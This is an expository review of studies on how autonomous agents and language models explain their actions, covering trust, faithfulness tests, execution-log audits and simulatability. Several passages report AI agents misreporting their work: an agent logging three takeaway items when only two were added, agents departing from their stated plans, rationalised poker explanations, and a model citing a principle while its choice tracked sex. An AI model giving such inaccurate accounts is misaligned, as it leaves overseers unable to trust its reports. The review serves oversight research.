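In a 2026 experiment, Winikoff recruited 161 people online to read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. Neither agent made a mistake in any scenario. One group read a full explanation of each action, another read a contrastive one, and a third read none. Winikoff removed 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers across two sets of questions about trust, which left 104.

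Participants rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5. For the pancake robot, the median was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). Both differences were statistically significant, though the drone's only narrowly. Participants who got no explanation gave median ratings of 3.33 for one system and 3.5 for the other, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of either group that got explanations.

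After each scenario, participants also said whether the system had done what it should. In two of the pancake scenarios, people given contrastive explanations were more confident of this than people given full ones. In two other scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident than people given a full one.

At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios:

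| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It wasn't at the station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a responder | It was there with the supplies, which it hadn't yet delivered | No clear preference |
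| Flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and wasn't at the depot | No clear preference |

Length alone doesn't explain the results very well, although Winikoff suspects that longer explanations lower people's confidence. The two full explanations that lowered confidence, for flipping the pancake and flying to the charging station, contained four reasons each, while those for the last two scenarios contained seven and had no significant effect. The charging explanation may have raised doubts because it ended with the drone saying it had received no new requests, when participants had just read that it had accepted one.

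Winikoff's other suspicion, that people sometimes hadn't expected the foil, fits their preferences better. Almost anyone would expect a cook to use a mixer, so "I do not have a mixer" answers an obvious question, but few people would wonder why a drone didn't charge its battery in mid-air.

The systems always acted correctly, so more trust was always warranted, and the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a drone that flew off to charge with a full battery. Each group also had only about 35 people, and those who trusted technology in general tended to trust both systems more, so a chance difference between the groups could have affected the results. Removing people for inconsistent answers about trust could also have affected the results, since the experiment measured trust.

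### Working out who caused a crash

An earlier experiment included an agent that sometimes crashed. *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) first reported it, and *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes it in more detail. In the experiment, 101 people in the UK viewed 24 driving scenes as sequences of still images. Some scenes were routine, while others included emergency vehicles, near misses or collisions. Captions explained what a self-driving car was doing by answering one of four questions, and each person saw only one type of caption. Participants then took a 30-question quiz on new scenes without explanations.

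| Question the captions answered | Average quiz score out of 30 | Average rating of the explanations out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not? | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if? | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What? | 16.1 | 2.83 |

Contrastive ("why not") captions led to the highest total score, but their lead over "why" captions wasn't statistically significant. They helped people more than any other type with the ten questions about which road user had broken a rule. They also made people somewhat better at predicting the car's next action.

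The wording may have contributed to this. In near misses and collisions, the contrastive captions stated the relevant traffic rule. One explained that the car couldn't continue because a vehicle had pulled out of a side road, and added that vehicles on side roads must give way, which came close to identifying who was at fault. The "what if" captions gave the outcome of an action, which is closer to a counterfactual explanation, and they led to the lowest scores. Knowing the rule may therefore have helped people more than the contrast did.

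None of the explanations clearly increased trust. Participants rated eight statements about self-driving cars before and after seeing the scenes, and most ratings fell. People who did better on the quiz didn't gain more trust (correlation 0.04).

Some of the fall may have been justified. One participant wrote that a self-driving car should avoid collisions more often than this one did. But the two sets of ratings aren't fully comparable, because the wording of the statements changed. Before the scenes, one statement began "I currently have confidence in autonomous vehicles", while the version shown afterwards mentioned "increased confidence". Someone who had trusted the cars all along could agree with the first version and disagree with the second.

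### Robots that explain their failures

A robot that admits a failure can still gain trust by explaining it well. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot trying to put a screw into a caddy, a small tray for parts. An experimenter made it fail in three ways: by emptying the screw bin, by moving the bin, or by putting the caddy out of reach. The robot then gave one of three explanations:

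- **No reason:** it couldn't complete its task.
- **Reactive:** it couldn't complete a step because an action had failed. For example, it couldn't pick up a screw because it hadn't been able to detect one.
- **Proactive:** something was wrong, so it wouldn't be able to complete a step.

To produce proactive explanations, the researchers added checks to the robot's program that monitor its assumptions, such as that the caddy is within reach. When an assumption is false, the robot can explain the problem before it attempts the action that would fail. The parcel robot could check the lift in the same way and combine a circumstance with a forecast: "The lift isn't working, so I won't be able to hand over the parcel."

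Each participant saw all three kinds of failure and all three explanations, one of each per video. They then chose the cause of the failure from a list:

| Cause of the failure | Correct with no reason | Correct with reactive explanation | Correct with proactive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty screw bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Moved screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

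Average trust was 3.66 out of 7 when the agent gave no reason, 4.08 with reactive explanations and 4.47 with proactive ones. Participants also found the proactive explanations better timed, and 127 of the 186 preferred them.

The proactive explanations differed from the others in both timing and content, so the experiment can't show how much the early warning mattered. Explaining the cause might have been enough to raise trust without it. It's also unclear how much of the extra trust was warranted. The trust questions covered the robot's competence and reliability as well as overall trust, and the robot failed in every video. Noticing problems early is a reason to trust the robot's warnings more, but it didn't make the robot any better at delivering screws.

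### Working with an agent that explains itself

In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues tested whether teams get more done when an agent explains its actions. They used a game in which a person and a software agent search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players can't see each other, so they have to send messages to avoid searching the same room or fetching the same block.

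Sixteen people played twice. In both games, the agent reported what it saw and what it was doing, such as going to a certain room. In one game, it also gave its goal, such as going there to search for an orange block. The teams took 596 seconds on average with these goal-based explanations and 593 without them.

People did feel better informed. They rated how well they knew what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 with explanations and 5.1 without. Ten of the 16 thought the agent gave too little information when it left out its goals, compared with one when it included them.

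Harbers and colleagues offer several reasons why the teams weren't faster. Reading the explanations may have taken as much time as they saved, and luck in finding blocks may have hidden any benefit. People could also usually guess the agent's goal from its actions, and many assumed from the start that it would cooperate. Completion times varied so much that a one-minute difference could easily have gone undetected in an experiment with 16 people.

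Explanations would probably help more if they changed what the other team member did, as the parcel robot's forecast about the lift could.

### Relying on reasons from a language model

Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, right or wrong, which makes warranted trust harder to achieve. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, half of them wrong.

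| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

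Every explanation Palod and colleagues tested widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the arguments for and against did, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided arguments led people to accept the fewest wrong answers, but with 25 people per group, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

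The participants' own impressions of the explanations were unreliable. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it after the answer was given. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

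Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose the model were right 95% of the time, and people who saw its full reasoning accepted right answers and wrong answers each at the same rate as before. False trust would fall from 42% to under 4%, even though these people would still accept more than half of the wrong answers.

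An agent could also use two-sided explanations for its actions. The parcel robot could say, "Charging first saves 9.6 minutes on average compared with going directly, but only if my battery gauge is right." That would give the companion a reason to look at the charge light.

A system could also choose which side to present according to how much the user trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The approach depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system at that moment.

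Trust can also depend on how confident an explanation sounds. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people checked facts. Cues about certainty and correct reasoning both increased trust. A confident tone is evidence of a right answer only if the model is right more often when it sounds confident.

### Overseeing LLM agents

Someone who relies on an LLM agent may have to check dozens of steps instead of one answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action and summaries of what it has done.

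In the first study, people working with the agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong when they asked it to compare aquarium ticket prices. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a takeaway order. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of its process. When they judged a wrong answer correct, they often justified this by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sequence of sensible steps can therefore increase trust in a result even when the agent has carried out one of them badly.

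The final study tested an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original interface. The study had few participants, so these results are tentative, but they suggest that people's confidence is not a reliable measure of how good an explanation is.

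Better agents won't necessarily solve this problem, because people check less when an agent usually succeeds. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one user described examining an AI system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing well. The researchers also had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it visibly failed a check, but they often missed defects that the checks didn't catch, and remained highly confident.

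Experienced developers also take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which they treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This is risky because the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests giving users evidence of what an agent did, such as screenshots or short video replays. A screenshot of the takeaway order would have shown two items, although the log listed three. But the user would still have to look at the screenshot, and they have little reason to if the agent has been right for weeks.

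## Whether the explanation is true of the agent

Suppose the parcel robot's programmer has set it to visit its charger at three every afternoon. One day its battery happens to be at 30% at three, and when its companion asks why it turned towards the charger, it says "my battery is at 30%". This is true, and it satisfies the companion, but the robot would have turned with a full battery too. If an office manager starts plugging it in over lunch, it will still go to the charger at three.

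A faithful explanation cites what produced the action, even if what it says is false. If a robot turns because a faulty gauge reads 30%, the explanation "my battery is at 30%" is faithful, although the battery is actually at some other level. If a timer made the robot turn, the same explanation would be unfaithful even if the battery were at 30%.

### Natural terms or real causes

People disagree about how much it matters whether an explanation is true of the agent. Some want explanations in the terms people naturally use for each other, such as beliefs, wants and preferences. Listeners already understand these terms, and Dennett's chess example shows that they can use them to predict a machine's behavior well. A full account of what produced the action might be useless by comparison. For a robot controlled by a neural network, it would list millions of multiplications.

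Others hold that an explanation is worthless unless it cites what produced the action. An explanation that merely fits the behaviour can fail as soon as the situation changes. It can also lead an engineer to fix the wrong part. If a timer sends a robot to its charger but the explanation cites a low battery, an engineer who wants fewer trips would replace the battery and leave the timer alone.

An explanation can be both faithful and in natural terms if those terms refer to parts of the agent that took part in the decision. A faithful explanation doesn't have to be complete. If the robot turned because a low battery made the direct route risky, "my battery is low" leaves out the whole calculation behind the choice of route but still cites a real cause. The two aims conflict when nothing in the agent corresponds to the words, or when the program that writes the explanation can't access the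 part that does.

### Where each kind of agent gets its answer

In a BDI agent, the explanation can come from the same beliefs and plans that produced the choice. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that guarantees the explainer access to them. The paper's example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. All of the rover's information passes through one component, which contains a BDI agent and an explainer. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the explainer looks up the belief that changed the plan and answers that there was an obstacle on the way to B. It could also show the operator an image of the obstacle.

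The explainer can also test its answers. When an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a waypoint beside a waste drum, the explainer has the agent do a dry run of that instruction and reports which condition blocked it. This requires an agent that can run its reasoning on request, and Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built one.

An explanation read from the right structure can still mislead if it cites a true but irrelevant condition, such as the second robot being out of reach, because this can suggest the wrong reason. The agent's beliefs may also come from a source the explainer can't read. If a neural network misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle, "there is an obstacle ahead" is faithful to the rover's belief, but nothing in the BDI agent explains why the network detected one.

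A planning program can compare two plans correctly without explaining why it chose one of them. Krarup and colleagues' system can tell a user that their idea would take 3.5 minutes longer, but it works this out only after the user asks. The planner may never have considered that idea. If so, it would be false to say that the planner rejected the idea for being slower, even though the idea is slower.

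A reinforcement learning agent that picks the action with the highest value can faithfully report the values it compared, because it chose by comparing them. But the values are learned estimates, so a faithful report can be wrong about what would happen. It is harder to establish that a goal-based explanation is true of the agent. If an observer infers from a policy graph that a robot intends to deliver a parcel, the intention is the observer's reading of the robot's behaviour, and the robot may contain nothing that represents a delivery.

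An LLM agent can fluently produce all four types of explanation without basing any of them on its decision process. When asked about the turn, a language model driving the parcel robot could mention the battery, the delivery, the slower alternatives and the trip upstairs in one paragraph, even if it had never requested an estimate for the second robot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that models can give coherent but misleading reasons because they lack facts, are biased or tend to agree with the user. One way to monitor an agent is to read the text in which it plans its actions, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

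### A test for each type

Each type of explanation makes a claim that someone can check by experiment. For the parcel robot, the tests might look like this:

| Type | The robot's answer | Test | Result that counts against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | "My battery is at 30%." | Repeat the decision with the battery at 80% | It still turns |
| Goal-based | "I want to deliver this parcel." | Put the charger out of order | It waits by the charger and keeps the parcel |
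| Counterfactual | "Going directly would take 24 minutes on average." | Send it directly many times | The average is much lower |
| Sequence-based | "I'll charge and then take the lift." | Watch what it does | It goes elsewhere although nothing has changed |

**State-based.** *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates tests of whether the circumstances cited in an explanation affected the agent's action. A language model drafts an explanation of what a policy did, breaks it into claims and records the source of the evidence for each. It then plans up to three tests for each doubtful claim, which typically change the state and rerun the policy to see which action it picks. A claim counts as verified only if it passes a test that could have contradicted it, so an inconclusive test leaves it unverified. If a test conflicts with less direct evidence, such as a noisy feature score, the test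 result takes precedence. Asking a language model whether its explanation sounds plausible does not make the explanation more faithful.

Testing an explanation by changing only one condition can still give the wrong result. If the robot turns at three o'clock or when its battery is low, it will still turn at three after the battery is charged, even though a low battery alone would have made it turn. To detect the battery's effect, the tester has to switch off the timer too.

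Randomness causes more trouble with language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the same model can respond to the same input with different answers and different explanations, so one run proves little. If the robot turns on nine runs out of ten with its battery at 30%, and on eight out of ten at 80%, the battery may have had no effect. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers worse, so the agent under test may not behave as it does in normal use.

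Testing a goal-based explanation requires a situation in which rival goals would lead to different actions. For example, if the charger is out of order, a robot that is delivering a parcel should hand it to a second robot, while one that is returning to its charger for the night has no reason to. The test can rule out only the rival goal that the tester thought of.

Testing the counterfactual explanation requires many trips, because a direct trip takes either 8 minutes or 48. After 100 trips, the measured average would typically be within about 2 minutes of the true one, which is close enough to tell 24 minutes from 14.4. This would show that the direct route is worse, but not that the robot rejected it for that reason. To test the reason, an engineer could change the robot's *estimate* for the direct route to 10 minutes. If the robot based its decision on the estimate, it should now go directly.

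Sequence-based explanations, which forecast what the agent will do next, are the easiest to check because anyone can wait and see whether the forecast is right. But a correct forecast doesn't show that the explanation came from the agent's plan, since a program that had only watched the robot for a month could make the same forecast. Editing the plan is a more informative test. If someone deletes the trip to the lift from a language model's written plan and the robot goes to the lift anyway, the plan wasn't guiding it.

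### Feature scores and logs

These tests require running the agent again. For an LLM agent that has already changed a booking or sent an email, this may be impossible, and the log of its actions, tool calls and results is often the best evidence left.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations from such logs with feature scores. They first scored how much each word influenced two programs that classified job adverts as IT jobs or not. When the adverts changed slightly, the word rankings stayed more similar for a simple statistical model (a correlation of 0.86) than for a neural network (0.61). For agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. GPT-5 checked each log against six rules without being told whether the run had succeeded.

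On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded in 38% of the runs where it lost track of the task's state and 74% of the other runs. Someone investigating a failed booking can find the step where the agent first got the state of the booking wrong, which an overall ranking of features does not show.

The comparison is less direct than it looks, because nobody scored the inputs to the agent's own choices. Chaduvula and colleagues turned each run into six labels, one per rule, and trained a small model to predict from them whether the run succeeded. They scored the labels with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Keeping to the user's intent scored highest, followed by keeping track of the state and using tools correctly. These scores explain the small model's predictions, but they don't show whether feature scores could explain why the agent called a particular tool.

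The faults found in the logs didn't necessarily cause the failures. A difficult booking might make an agent both lose track and fail, even if losing track didn't cause the failure. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful airline runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempted more complicated calls made more small mistakes and recovered from them.

### Building an explanation from the log

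Logs can be far too long for users to read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, convert them into explanations in four steps:

1. A language model divides the user's request into requirements that can be checked separately.
2. For each step of the log, the model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes which ones the evidence supports, and cites a log entry for every proposal.
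3. An ordinary program discards proposals whose citations don't exist or are of the wrong kind. It then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and produces a structured report.
4. A language model puts the report into prose and may use nothing else.

Suppose someone asks the parcel robot to deliver a parcel and get a signature. If the robot says the job is done but the log contains no signature, the report labels the requirement "ungrounded". If the log contains a signature but the robot goes back for another, the report uses the label "missed external evidence". The report separates evidence in the robot's own notes from evidence returned by its tools, so a note that reads "signature obtained" can't be mistaken for the signature itself.

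The researchers ran the method on 548 logs from three agents that answered research questions. For 32 of the logs, a person built a reference report by hand. The method's reports recovered 82% of the reference on average. When the same language model filled in the same kind of report in one go, it recovered 6%, and 74% of its reports scored zero. The scoring was strict, since one wrong status or citation made a whole entry count as an error. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also small, and a stronger model might do much better without the extra steps.

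Human evaluators rated 97% of the full method's prose explanations positively overall, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly from the log. They considered 73% of the direct explanations reasonably exhaustive but rejected 46% outright as unfaithful to the log, so an explanation can mention most of the important steps and still describe them incorrectly.

A language model was a poor substitute for these human evaluators. Among 23 direct explanations that both judged, people rated 22% positively for overall quality and the model rated 83% positively. The model did better when it was given the structured report and asked to judge faithfulness, identifying 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful. These disagreements are a reason for caution about any diagnosis of an agent that depends on a language model's judgement, including GPT-5's labels for the airline runs.

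Vineis and colleagues claim that their explanations are faithful to the log, not to what happened inside the model. A log can show that the robot read its battery level and then drove to the charger, but not that the reading caused it to do so. To test that, someone would have to give the model a different reading at that point and see what it did.

### What agents say, believe and do

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches, checking explanations against a record and then changing what the agent believed. Six language models played poker against each other and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. Poker suits this test because software can calculate a player's chance of winning and compare it with the player's stated reasons.

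The researchers recorded three things:

- **What the agent said.** Before each action, the model wrote a short rationale and a structured record of its decision.
- **What it believed.** After each hand, it updated numerical profiles of its opponents, with ratings for traits such as aggressiveness and tolerance of risk.
- **What it did.** The record included every fold, call and raise, along with the odds at that moment.

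A set of fixed rules and a language model then audited 2,427 decisions. They classed an explanation as rationalised if it contradicted the action or the odds, gave an implausible justification or left out a belief that mattered. The language model classed 31% of explanations as rationalised in the first round of betting, when players have seen only their own cards. This rose to 61% after the first shared cards appeared and was 64% to 65% for the rest of the hand. The fixed rules classed fewer explanations as rationalised, but the share also rose, from 15% in the first round to 39% in the last.

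The models' explanations therefore fitted the game less well as it became more complicated. It is harder to say whether they also became less *faithful*. A model that raised because it had misread its cards, and said so, would have given the true cause of its action but could still fail the audit. A model could also pass the audit by giving a sensible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

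Explanations were classed as rationalised for 77% of high-risk actions and 38% of the others. This gap may not mean that the high-risk explanations were worse, because the fixed rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions, which suggests that risk itself counted as a sign of a bad explanation.

To find out whether the stated beliefs affected the play, the researchers edited them. They changed one rating p, between 0 and 1, to

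p′ = σ(logit(p) ± 2.5)

where logit converts the rating to an unlimited scale and σ converts it back. An opponent rated 0.5 for aggressiveness would become 0.92 or 0.08. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and each model made its decisions again, in 50 repetitions.

Editing the aggressiveness rating changed 25.3% of the original actions, averaged over the six models. Rerunning the models without the edit changed 24.6%, so by this measure the edit had almost no effect beyond the models' ordinary randomness.

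Wang, Zhang and colleagues still conclude that the beliefs influenced the actions, because the changes mostly went in the expected direction, with a consistency of 0.89 on their measure. The totals make this hard to accept. If the beliefs guided play, raising and lowering the opponents' rating should have moved the share of folds in opposite directions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about 5 percentage points less often both when the rating went up and when it went down. For most of the other models, the share of folds also moved the same way after both edits.

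So the profiles may describe the opponents well but have little effect on the next action. The models agreed on which opponents were aggressive, which is easy to see from the betting, but disagreed about the opponents' tolerance of risk. For the parcel robot, the equivalent would be a language model that keeps an accurate note of its battery level but turns to the charger just as often whatever the note contains. All six models date from 2025 and several are small versions, so newer ones may use their notes more consistently.

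### Whether a model's own account helps people predict it

If nobody can observe the cause directly, observers can test an explanation indirectly by using it to make predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

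The observers in this study were five other language models. They saw a question, the answer and a similar question, and predicted the answer to the similar one with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If observers are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 25%.

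Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Larger models in the Qwen family gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15%, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning they led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

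The wider results don't suggest that concealing a bias is the usual cause of misleading explanations, although it looks like the cause here. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two cases differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly struggle to describe how they use the information that matters most.

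*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found that human observers also predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions more accurately after reading its explanation. In the same experiment, language models acting as observers gained about as much from explanations written after the answer as from reasoning written before it. The gains were 32 and 30 percentage points respectively for the weaker observer, and 16 and 15 for the stronger one. The model observers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often.

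An explanation written afterwards was just as useful for prediction, even though it can't have produced the answer. One possible reason is that the model has some self-knowledge, which Mayne and colleagues favour because a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But training could also produce this result without introspection. A model that learned in training that age matters a great deal in heart disease will tend both to rely on age and to mention it, without examining its own decision. That would reconcile the positive results with the doubts in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

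An explanation that cites the wrong cause can also score well on a prediction test. Mayne and colleagues drew their similar cases from real data, which keeps the cases realistic but also preserves the patterns in that data. If the parcel robot's battery usually runs low in mid-afternoon, "I charge after three" would help an observer predict nearly every recorded trip, even if the robot has no timer.
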